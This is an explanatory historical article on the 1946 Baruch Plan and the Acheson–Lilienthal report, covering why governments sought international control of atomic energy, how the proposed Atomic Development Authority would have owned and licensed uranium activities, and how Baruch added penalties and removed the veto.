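# The Baruch Plan and the proposed international atomic authority

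## Why did governments want international control of atomic energy in 1945?

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal for the international control of atomic energy, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would have owned or controlled the world's uranium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and inspected for violations, while states kept their sovereignty in everything else. Most of the design came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which five consultants had written for the State Department that March. Baruch added penalties that no great power could block. The Soviet Union responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons by treaty and destroy the existing ones first. The two governments never agreed, and no body with the Authority's powers has ever existed.

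The United States made this offer while it alone had the bomb. It did so partly because of the physics of uranium and partly because of a belief that the American lead would be short, though several powerful people in Washington disagreed.

### Uranium and the two bomb materials

The bombs of 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. A neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, strikes the nucleus and splits it into lighter ones, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. When each round of splitting sets off the next, the process is called a chain reaction, and material that can sustain one is called fissionable material.

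Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. Fewer than one atom in a hundred is uranium-235, which splits readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly does not. A separation plant uses the tiny difference in weight to concentrate the uranium-235 until there is enough for a bomb. The other way to make bomb material is to produce plutonium in a pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. In a pile, natural uranium spaced out in graphite sustains a slow, controlled chain reaction. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns within days into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

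Both routes start from uranium. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (the Acheson–Lilienthal report), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) called uranium the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction, and they did not expect further discoveries to change this. Thorium, which is slightly more abundant, can also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. This dependence on uranium made the bomb easier to control, because a material as common as clay or iron would have been far too plentiful to monitor.

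A nuclear power programme needs nearly everything a bomb programme does. A country that wants electricity from the atom has to mine uranium, refine it, perhaps enrich it, and run it through a reactor, which makes plutonium whatever its owners intend. The two programmes differ clearly only near the end, when a state turns the concentrated material into a weapon. Barnard and colleagues described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A state that promised not to build bombs but kept its own plants would therefore give its neighbours little assurance beyond its word.

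### The case for control, from Bohr to Stimson

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British and American bomb project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he raised the problem of control with Winston Churchill in May 1944, more than a year before the first test, and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr mainly argued that the wartime allies should consult early, before anyone used the weapon. In a memorandum of July 1944, later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that without agreement on control "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" to human security. He thought the shared danger gave the allies an unusual opportunity, because any confidence they built over the bomb might extend to their other disputes. By March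 1945 he was writing that safety against secret preparations would require opening every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to international control.

Neither leader was persuaded. When they met at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of informing the world about the bomb project in order to seek an international agreement (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). ("Tube Alloys" was the project's British code name.) They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

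Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, met Roosevelt a few days later. He came away suspecting that the President meant to keep the bomb between the United States and Britain and use it to maintain world peace. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Bush told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that such a policy might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts of its own and end in a catastrophic conflict. At Stimson's urging, Bush and his colleague James Conant set out an alternative in a memorandum of 30 September 1944. They argued that secrecy could cause the arms race its defenders hoped to avoid. They proposed the free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, which would have unimpeded access to laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world. The memorandum's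 concerns also included the possibility of enormously powerful hydrogen bombs, according to Burr (2005) in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Stimson a report. *The "Franck Report"* (1945) is best known for opposing the use of the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee objected largely because such an attack would hurt the prospects of international control. It argued that a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it very difficult to persuade others to trust its wish to abolish such weapons. The committee preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. Even if no agreement was possible, it considered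 early use a mistake, because this would start the arms race sooner and the United States had every reason to lengthen its head start. But the committee admitted that other governments might already know a good deal about the project, in which case delay would gain nothing and add to the mistrust.

The same scientists outlined two ways control might work, both complicated by the overlap with civilian power. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no state could separate fissionable isotopes on a large scale, but that would also rule out atomic power. Or it could permit unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium mined, but states would then accumulate material that they could quickly turn into bombs. The scientists mentioned denaturing as a remedy, diluting fissionable material with another isotope so that it could still be used for power but not readily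 for weapons.

Stimson took longest to make up his mind. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, he had asked whether any system of control would let the United States safely share atomic secrets with a police state. Eight weeks later, he had decided that the United States could not use the bomb to pressure the Soviets into changing their system, and that waiting for the system to change would take too long. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, recommended a direct offer to Moscow after discussion with the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided that none of the three governments ever used one without the consent of the other two. Stimson argued that if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously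 on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build a bomb. He accepted that his approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. He also insisted that the offer come from Washington rather than an international conference, because he thought the Soviets would not take a conference's loose debates seriously.

### How long would the monopoly last?

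Much of the disagreement in Washington was over how long the Soviet Union would need to develop atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, argued that it would take twenty years. On that estimate, the American monopoly was worth keeping. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had written in April that if the United States continued to lead, its future would be much safer and the chances of world peace much better. James Byrnes, whom Truman made Secretary of State that summer, wanted to press on with research and production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable.

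Bush and Conant had estimated that the Soviet Union was three or four years from a bomb. Franck's committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the existing American head start, and eight or ten to catch up if the United States kept working hard.

The case for a long American monopoly, as Barnard and colleagues summarised it, was that the work required so much technical experience that no independent effort could match the American results, and that hardly any other country had reached the necessary industrial level. Sceptics replied that competent physicists everywhere knew the basic science, and that the technology belonged to the same general industry that every country was trying to build anyway. Some people hoped that controlling the ore would preserve the monopoly even if secrecy could not. Franck's committee granted that the largest known deposits were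 in Western hands. But it noted that there were old mines in Czechoslovakia, and thought the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, was too likely to find large reserves of its own for the West to rely on controlling the ore.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the scientists' estimate was much closer than Groves's. The date is an imperfect test of their reasoning, though, because they had based it on open science and ordinary industrial capacity, and Soviet intelligence had penetrated the American project. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman hinted at it in Potsdam.

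Little of the disagreement concerned the very long run. The two camps differed over whether the American monopoly would last long enough to exploit. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) had told Truman in April that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not stay alone in it indefinitely. Groves's estimate of twenty years also assumed that the monopoly would end. In his September memorandum, Stimson wrote that whether the Soviets took as few as four years or as many as twenty to get the bomb mattered far less than whether they would then be willing partners in keeping the peace.

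### The Agreed Declaration

Stimson's proposal failed in the Cabinet. When he presented it on 21 September 1945, his last day in office, the discussion turned to whether America should share its secrets. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing them. Byrnes's approach also failed. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* recounts that he went to the foreign ministers' conference in London expecting the bomb to make the Soviets more accommodating, but Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, asked whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket". The conference made little progress, and Byrnes came home with little interest in any negotiations on atomic energy.

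A deadline moved policy along. The British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, were due in Washington in mid-November, and a week beforehand Byrnes asked Bush for a paper. Bush proposed three stages. Nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information under an inspection system to guard against cheating, and finally all agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. His plan referred the whole matter to the United Nations, the multinational forum that Stimson had warned against. Byrnes liked this because it let him put off dealing directly with the Soviets on matters of substance. Both conviction and the convenience of delay therefore contributed to the American commitment to international control.

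On 15 November 1945 the three leaders issued their Agreed Declaration, which Bush had largely drafted and which Truman read aloud at a news conference (Truman Library, 1945). Its first paragraph set out the premises for everything that followed: the new discoveries had given humanity "means of destruction hitherto unknown", there could be "no adequate military defense" against them, and no single nation could "in fact have a monopoly" on their use.

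Atomic weapons were too destructive for governments to ignore. If there was no defence against them and no monopoly on them could last, neither armed forces nor secrecy could keep a country safe. It would be safe only if other countries did not build the weapons, and they were unlikely to agree to that unless the same rule bound everyone. Governments therefore wanted international control.

The three premises do not rule out the possibility that a country without a defence might still deter attack by threatening to retaliate. Franck's committee had tried to answer this objection in June. It argued that a larger stock of bombs would not protect the United States from sudden attack, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be more tempted to strike first. Barnard and colleagues added that American institutions and the country's traditional reluctance to begin wars would put it at a disadvantage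 wherever surprise was decisive. These fears were reasonable in 1945, but they were judgements about how governments would behave, and so were less certain than the premises about destruction and defence.

Barnard and colleagues thought the premise that no nation could have a monopoly was "perhaps the most controversial" of the three. They found general agreement among the experts that there was no defence against atomic weapons. But anyone who sided with Groves on how long the monopoly would last could accept everything else in the Declaration and still see no hurry.

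The leaders also conceded that no system of safeguards (measures to detect or prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons) could by itself guarantee protection against a nation bent on aggression. Only preventing war could offer complete protection, they said, an idea that led some scientists to call for a world government. The leaders offered to exchange basic science at once with any nation that would reciprocate. They would share detailed industrial information only when effective and enforceable safeguards existed, because the military use of atomic energy depended largely on the same methods and processes.

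### The Moscow agreement and the new commission

In December 1945, Byrnes took the plan for a United Nations commission to a meeting of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow. The Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda, and they surprised him by agreeing to the plan with one exception. They insisted that the commission report to the Security Council and answer to it "in matters affecting security", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

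The Security Council is the United Nations body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Each of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto any substantive decision by voting against it. In the General Assembly, where the majority ruled, most members were politically closer to Washington than to Moscow. The Soviet amendment therefore let Moscow stop any action by the commission that it objected to.

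The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, or UNAEC, in January 1946. It gave the new body the four tasks that the Agreed Declaration had listed, asking it for specific proposals:

- for the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- for as much control of atomic energy as it would take to confine it to peaceful uses;
- for the elimination from national armaments of atomic weapons and all other major weapons of mass destruction;
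- for effective safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect complying states against violations and evasions.

The mandate did not specify whether existing bombs should be eliminated before or after the safeguards were working. The three leaders had asked for separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next, but they had described only the first two, an exchange of scientists and scientific information and then a survey of the world's raw materials. The United States also had no plan yet to put before the commission. On 7 January Byrnes had appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to develop one. Its consultants soon concluded that inspection alone would fail and that an international agency should own and run the dangerous plants.

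## How would the Atomic Development Authority have worked?

Acheson's committee had five members: Acheson himself, Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. At their first meeting, on 14 January 1946, they decided they could not discuss safeguards apart from a plan, and on 23 January they asked a board of five consultants to devise one. David Lilienthal led the board. He chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that ran dams and power stations across the American South. The others were Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a chemist and vice-president of Monsanto; Harry Winne, in charge of engineering policy at General Electric; and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

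Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among the five, and he probably shaped the result more than anyone else. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls him the report's primary author, and a Wilson Center working paper credits him with winning over both the consultants and Acheson's committee. The five men gave the problem nearly all their time for seven weeks and toured Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, the uranium separation site in Tennessee. They had expected to list several alternatives, with the weaknesses of each, and to recommend none, but they eventually agreed on a single plan, which they called "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build". The State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

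### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants started from the usual proposal in 1945, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security. Under that proposal, states would have promised not to make bombs but kept their own mines and plants for peaceful work, which an international agency would have inspected.

The first difficulty for inspectors was that peaceful and military work overlap, so an inspector at a national plutonium pile would have to work out what its owners intend. Barnard and colleagues held that outside control of any single step between the ore and the bomb would be too unreliable to be the only safeguard, so inspectors would also have to cover every step on every route.

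The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting. Atomic technology was changing fast, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. An operator who planned to cheat would keep his discoveries secret. The consultants thought the only remedy was for the controlling agency to do its own research and run its own plants.

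The consultants also doubted that good people would become inspectors. The work would consist of policing, auditing and looking for signs of bad faith, which they thought would give inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They expected it to attract the sort of man who had once joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. Yet the agency would need many inspectors. One estimate they cited was that a single nationally run diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through fine barriers, would need 300 to guard against diversion. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, question them regardless of rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Companies would have to expose some industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would find all this as obnoxious as anyone else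 would.

Barnard and colleagues considered these human problems more important than the technical ones, and rivalry between nations the most important of all. Every inspection would cast doubt on the host government's honesty in front of its own citizens. Sooner or later an official would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector, or someone would accuse him of it. Meanwhile, each state would be securing ore and building up its atomic industry, as the agreement allowed, and would see its neighbours doing the same. A government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong incentive to start its own secret programme. The consultants expected these pressures to be far more powerful than the existing rivalry over oil.

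This argument is firmest on the overlap between peaceful and military work, which is a matter of physics. The consultants' claims about recruits and friction were forecasts, extrapolated from much milder cases of one organisation inspecting another, and the figure of 300 applied to one type of plant. Today's inspectors work in much the conditions that the consultants thought hopeless, according to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes from 2021. The consultants still called inspection a vital part of any system, and wanted to reduce what inspectors had to look for until the job became possible.

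### Making the act illegal, whatever its purpose

The Baruch Plan would have changed what counted as a violation. Under a system that let any state mine uranium for peaceful use, subject to inspection, a new mine would not be evidence of cheating. Inspectors would have to measure the ore, follow it to the refinery, follow the metal into a reactor and account for the plutonium that came out. They would have evidence of cheating only when some of the material went missing, and by then the state might be well on its way to a bomb.

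Only an international agency would have been allowed to own or mine uranium, so a mine opened by anyone else would itself have been a violation. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light", and other governments would not have needed to wait for evidence that the ore was going to be misused. The same rule would have applied to a plutonium pile, even if the state that built it said it wanted only the electricity. Interference with one of the agency's own plants would have been the clearest warning.

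A secret bomb programme needs a mine, a refinery, a reactor or a separation plant, and a weapons factory. Under this rule, each would be illegal from the day work began. The consultants accepted that camouflage or a remote site might make any one of these much harder to find, but they thought a programme large enough to threaten anyone would involve too many separate undertakings to stay hidden. They also thought the rule would weaken the motive to cheat, because states would no longer be competing legally for ore.

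The ban on national mines and plants is the most original part of the report. It replaces a hard question about a government's intentions with an easier one about whether a mine or plant exists. Somebody would still have to find an illegal mine, and other governments would have to respond once it was found. The ban also works only if it has no exceptions, since authorising even one national mine would mean having to judge its purpose. The consultants wrote that a violation would call for preventive action but did not specify any penalties, which Baruch later added.

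### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants divided the field between dangerous activities, which only an agency they named the Atomic Development Authority could carry out, and safe ones, which states and their citizens could pursue. They had considered giving the Authority a monopoly of everything atomic but rejected the idea. In the Acheson–Lilienthal report, they warned that such a monopoly would be hard to live under, might deprive the scheme of public support, and would bring back, to a lesser degree, the irritation and deceit they expected from a system of pure inspection.

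They called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium in suitable quality and quantity, and turning it into a weapon. A plant was dangerous even if it could do this only after minor changes, and even if a state would need several other plants to complete a bomb. Mining was therefore dangerous, although a mine is a long way from a weapon. On this test, the Authority alone would carry out:

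- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium-235 by any method then known;
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research and development on atomic explosives.

States, companies and universities could carry out:

- scientific, medical and industrial work with radioactive tracers, which the consultants saw no reason to limit;
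- research in small reactors running on denatured fuel, at power levels too low to make a significant amount of bomb material;
- power generation in large reactors running on denatured fuel, which the consultants considered a more marginal case and wanted to supervise.

Both kinds of reactor depended on denaturing, which meant diluting the fissionable material with another isotope of the same element, as Franck's committee had suggested. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes, so recovering the pure material would require a separation plant like the one at Oak Ridge, though smaller. An installation was clearly safe if its material was denatured, it held too little for a bomb, and it did not make large quantities of new material. With some supervision, the consultants were willing to accept material that was either denatured or small in quantity.

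The consultants applied this to power reactors of between 100,000 and 1,000,000 kilowatts. A state that wanted bombs from such a reactor would have to shut it down, remove the intensely radioactive waste from the fuel, separate out the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The consultants estimated that this might take two or three years and yield a small number of weapons. Some supervision would still be necessary, because a state could make new bomb material by slipping uranium or thorium into the reactor's structure. To prevent this, they suggested building the structure from iron or lead parts that nobody could remove.

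However, the safe reactors could not exist without dangerous ones. Their fuel would have to come from the Authority's production plants, which would also generate a great deal of heat. Barnard and colleagues calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. If atomic power became a large industry, about half of it would therefore belong to the Authority. The safe reactors would also have to wait several years for the production plants to make enough fuel. The consultants thought this delay was fortunate because it would leave time to study how to supervise the reactors.

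Secrecy prevented any public explanation of what the denaturants were, and readers drew large conclusions from a few sentences. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. Groves then convened twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. The State Department (1946) issued their statement as a press release on 9 April. The scientists wrote that a system based on denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that the report had never claimed it could. Building a plant to remove the denaturant and using it to process enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a state that already had such a plant would need only months. The scientists considered it unwise to count on even a year unless other governments had reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

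They added that denaturing some materials would make a weapon much less effective but would not prevent an atomic explosion. Denaturing therefore gave the most protection when the Authority already controlled enrichment, and it could not replace the other parts of the system.

### What the Authority would own, run and license

The Authority's first task was to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would own or lease the deposits wherever they occurred in useful quantities. It would do all the mining, run the refineries and hold the stockpiles. It would sell by-products such as vanadium and radium commercially, and supply the small amounts of uranium and thorium that ordinary industry already used. Its geologists would survey the world continuously, with a right to return to any region when new knowledge justified it. The consultants expected these surveys to give the Authority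 a better idea of where to look for an illegal mine than any force of inspectors could have. They also hoped that it would need less access over time as it ruled out areas.

The second task was production. The Authority would take over the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, in Washington State, where the United States made its plutonium, and build others elsewhere. The existing piles ran at too low a temperature to generate electricity, so one of the Authority's first research problems would be to design piles that could.

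The Authority would also research atomic explosives, even though it existed to prevent their use. The consultants reasoned that weapons design was at an early stage, that ignorance about it was dangerous, and that it was unsafe to leave the research to rival nations. The Authority had to be the first to know if a new material could be used in a bomb, so that it could extend its controls in time. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that the work would also help the Authority recruit, because an agency that only did policing would neither attract nor keep the scientists it needed. It compared atomic energy to air transport, a growing business that had drawn able young people to the airlines.

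The Authority would license the activities left to states, dealing with governments rather than with private groups inside their countries. It would usually keep ownership of the fissionable material it produced, so that it could set conditions on the material's use. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, receive advice and approval, and then lease denatured fuel. The lease would give the Authority's staff a right of entry. These visitors would often be researchers or engineers who offered help with the reactor as well as inspecting it, and the consultants expected hosts to resent them less than policemen and hide less from them.

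As a result, the Authority would do little formal inspection apart from its work on raw materials. It could prevent diversion in its own plants at the planning stage, by choosing layouts, accounting systems and separation methods that made losses easy to spot. It could leave a deposit unmined if the ore would be too hard to account for. It could also watch for large, unexplained demands for electricity through its contact with national power companies, since separation plants used enormous amounts.

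The Authority might still suspect sites that it had no right to enter. The consultants suggested that it take its evidence to an outside body such as the International Court. If the judges found the case adequate, they might ask the state to admit the Authority's staff. The consultants thought this intruded little enough on sovereignty to be practical, but they admitted that it left many questions unanswered. The obvious one is what would happen if the state refused.

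The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left many questions to the negotiators who would write the Authority's charter. It suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. It did not settle how to compensate the owners of ore, which of several competing mines to work, how to finance the Authority at the start, or who could reclassify an activity when new discoveries made it dangerous. The report expressed the belief that such problems had practical answers, but it offered only illustrations for most of them.

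### Strategic balance

The Authority's plants would be in countries strong enough to seize them, and the consultants did not think the Authority could defend them by force. They wrote that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". They proposed instead to create what they called a strategic balance by spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country could gain a lasting lead by seizing those on its own territory.

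If a government seized the Authority's plants on its territory, everyone would know at once. Other governments could take over the plants on their own territory and begin making weapons with similar equipment at nearly the same time. The Acheson–Lilienthal report estimated that the aggressor would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to influence a war significantly. To protect this margin, the Authority would keep its stockpiles as small as was economically sensible, denature them where it could, and design its plants so that they never held much material that anyone could quickly use in bombs.

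Under the plan, a state could therefore still return to making atomic weapons, openly or in secret. The plan aimed to make this "breakout" slow and visible, and to ensure that other states could match it. Nuclear Policy 101 concludes that enforcement relied heavily on states' willingness to go to war. The arrangement resembles deterrence, except that each side would hold the means of making bombs rather than the bombs.

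This arrangement had drawbacks that the consultants only partly discussed. A real balance would require large atomic plants in the Soviet Union, which had none, and the Authority would have to build them using knowledge that the Americans supplied. If the plan later collapsed, the Soviet government would be left with the plants. The consultants also wrote that no major power would need to feel insecure, but a small country with no plants on its soil would have nothing to seize if another country seized the plants on its own territory.

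Balance also conflicted with economics, because the Authority would have to distribute its production plants mainly for security, even if other countries needed the power more. To soften this conflict, the consultants proposed that a host country choose the site within its borders. The Authority would hand over electricity or steam at the plant, and the host would decide how to distribute it. Security would matter less in siting the safe power reactors, so the Authority might allocate these by competitive bidding. Countries short of coal, oil and water power would presumably offer the most.

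### The stages of the transition

None of this could happen immediately, and until it did the United States would still have the only bombs. The consultants therefore fixed the order of some steps but not the timing of others. The Authority had to begin with raw materials, because nothing else would work until it controlled them. Production plants and then explosives would follow. Governments could negotiate when the United States would hand over its plants, stop making bombs and give up its stockpile. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs only at some stage after the Authority began work. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, attributes the step-by-step approach to the committee's insistence.

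Information would pass to international control in stages too. At the start, the members of the UNAEC would need enough theory to judge whether the proposals were workable. Once governments had set up the Authority, it would need most of the remaining scientific information. It would need industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the details of bomb construction only when it took over research on explosives.

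American officials worried most about the early disclosures, because they would come before any controls existed. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and ore to build atomic weapons within five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could build them within five years, and it thought the disclosures would make no appreciable difference to a slower programme. The consultants were less sure. They thought the disclosures might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time, and that no reliable estimate was possible without knowing what the rival already knew.

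To show how little they were asking for, the consultants compared their request with the recommendations of an earlier committee of seven scientists, which had sorted the project's secrets into three classes. The committee wanted to publish the first class immediately and the second eventually, even without international control, because it believed secrecy would hold back American science. It wanted to keep the third class secret until effective control existed. The consultants found that the UNAEC would need some of the first class, about a third of the second and none of the third.

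The consultants assured American readers that if the scheme broke down during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because it would still have plants on its soil. Other countries had reason to find this less reassuring, since they would have to accept foreign geologists and give up control of their ore near the beginning, while the American bombs might remain until near the end. The consultants acknowledged that the order and timing of the steps might decide whether other governments accepted the plan, but they treated this as a separate problem for diplomats that would not affect whether the system could work once it was in place.

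### How the technical premises held up

The consultants claimed only that their technical assumptions had a reasonable prospect of lasting a decade or two. The most basic assumption, that atomic weapons require uranium, has lasted longer. Every atomic weapon built since has depended on uranium, either directly or to make plutonium and other bomb materials.

The consultants were too cautious about fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. They wrote that it required temperatures of many millions of degrees, and that sustaining it on earth would be impossible for the foreseeable future. But a hydrogen bomb needs those temperatures only for an instant, and a fission explosion can supply them. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Because hydrogen bombs need a fission bomb to set them off, control of uranium would have covered them too. But they are so powerful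 that a handful could decide a war. The consultants had based their year of warning on the time needed to make enough fission bombs to matter, and hydrogen bombs would have made that estimate less reassuring.

The assumption about ore held up less well. Barnard and colleagues described uranium as relatively abundant and expected explorers to find many new sources, but they thought it was highly concentrated only under very special geological conditions, which would limit the areas to survey and control. This was plausible at the time, because there were few known sources of suitable ore. The most important was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where the ore was typically 65 per cent uranium. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more ore, and Summerscales concludes that control of the mines was no longer workable.

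That conclusion may be too strong for the consultants' version of control. However many deposits there were, an unauthorised mine would still have been illegal and a warning sign. But the Authority would have had to monitor far more land and buy out far more owners. A government that wanted only a few bombs could also have mined ore too poor for any power company to use. Control of raw materials would still have helped, but it could not have helped as much as the consultants intended.

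Enrichment changed even more. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, though they added that it was "not a law of nature". Modern plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outward. They use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion does and fit into much smaller buildings. Iran was already building a centrifuge plant at Natanz when an exile group exposed it in 2002. Inspectors could no longer rely on size and power consumption, two of the best clues to a secret enrichment plant in 1946. The twelve scientists had also thought that, before anyone relied on denaturing, it was essential to be sure that nobody had a plant capable of removing the denaturant. Centrifuges made it harder to be sure of this.

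Denaturing works far better for uranium than for plutonium. Uranium-235 mixed with enough uranium-238 cannot make a practical bomb until someone enriches it again. The candidates for denaturing plutonium are heavier isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, which give off heat and stray neutrons. The neutrons can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Nuclear Policy 101 reports that bomb designers had ideas for overcoming this problem even before the first test in 1945, and proved them in tests later that decade. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors can produce an explosion equivalent to several thousand tons of TNT or more. Nobody needs to remove the denaturant first, so a diversion would take considerably less time than the two or three years the consultants expected.

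Uranium fuel has a different problem, because the denaturant for uranium-235 is uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium that chemists can extract. Barnard and colleagues wrote that a safe power reactor would not produce new fissionable material as long as nobody added uranium or thorium to it, but denatured uranium fuel already contains uranium-238. The Authority would have owned the fuel, and could have reduced the danger by requiring in every lease that users return it promptly after use. Without a rule like this, large power reactors would have belonged among the dangerous activities, and the Authority would have had to run nearly all atomic power itself. That would have brought it close to the complete monopoly that the consultants had rejected.

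## What did Baruch change, and did the changes matter?

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to put the American case to the UNAEC. Baruch, who was seventy-five, had made a fortune in finance and served presidents in various posts since the First World War, but he had played no part in the report. By June he had accepted most of it and added penalties for violations and a rule that no government could veto them.

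### Why Truman and Byrnes chose him

Truman and Byrnes needed someone Congress would trust. In March, Congress was still fighting over who should control atomic energy at home and how much information the government could release, and many members wanted to release very little. Wu concludes that the administration apparently hoped Baruch would win it more freedom to negotiate. Before the government had settled its policy, Baruch pledged to the Senate in writing that the United States would sign no treaty and reveal no secrets until safeguards existed, and would enter no agreement without Congress's consent. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee then promised to confirm him without a hearing.

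Baruch drew his advisers mainly from business. John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt were bankers, Fred Searls was a mining engineer, and Herbert Swope was a former newspaper editor. Richard Tolman, a physicist who had advised Groves during the war, became the scientific adviser.

Baruch also asked Acheson's committee and its consultants to stay on. They declined, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him. Hancock had not wanted the consultants anyway, since he thought scientists brought the rigidity of their own field to politics and negotiation. After that, the Authority's designers met only occasionally with the people who would negotiate for it. Baruch resented the publication of the report because he feared that readers would take it for settled policy and see him as a mere "messenger boy".

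### How the policy took shape

On 5 April Oppenheimer went through the report with members of the delegation at Baruch's home. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer considered the proposed system entirely incompatible with the existing Soviet system. He thought the United States should make an honourable offer to find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate. He also trusted the American people to act quickly if a foreign country broke the agreement. Hancock was much less confident. He noted that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet the other countries had not prepared. He thought it would take a great deal to make Americans attack a violator with atomic bombs, and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

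Baruch first proposed that the UNAEC negotiate general disarmament, because he believed that no plan confined to atomic energy could give a real guarantee. Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake, and a member of the Senate's atomic energy committee advised him to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch then made the atomic treaty as strict as he could, to compensate for the disarmament plan he had lost.

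Acheson's committee and the consultants all opposed the idea of penalties when Baruch's team raised it. They apparently thought penalties were unworkable in the political conditions of the time. Baruch's team replied that the Acheson–Lilienthal report offered only a warning device. Lilienthal conceded this, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable.

Baruch kept pressing Byrnes, and Truman eventually approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto. The State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations*, a list of official documents, places Truman's memorandum to Baruch under 7 June, a week before the speech, and the service chiefs' letters to Baruch after it. This order suggests that the military advice arrived too late to affect the decision, and Wu also found that it played no part in the discussions that settled policy. The chiefs disagreed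 in any case. Dwight Eisenhower of the army and Chester Nimitz of the navy doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while Carl Spaatz of the air forces supported them.

The plan was official policy, not just Baruch's own. At a news conference on 20 June, Truman endorsed every provision and said that Baruch had spoken at his direction (Truman Library, 1946). When a reporter asked whether the position was negotiable, Truman replied that of course there would be negotiation.

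### The speech and the Acheson–Lilienthal report compared

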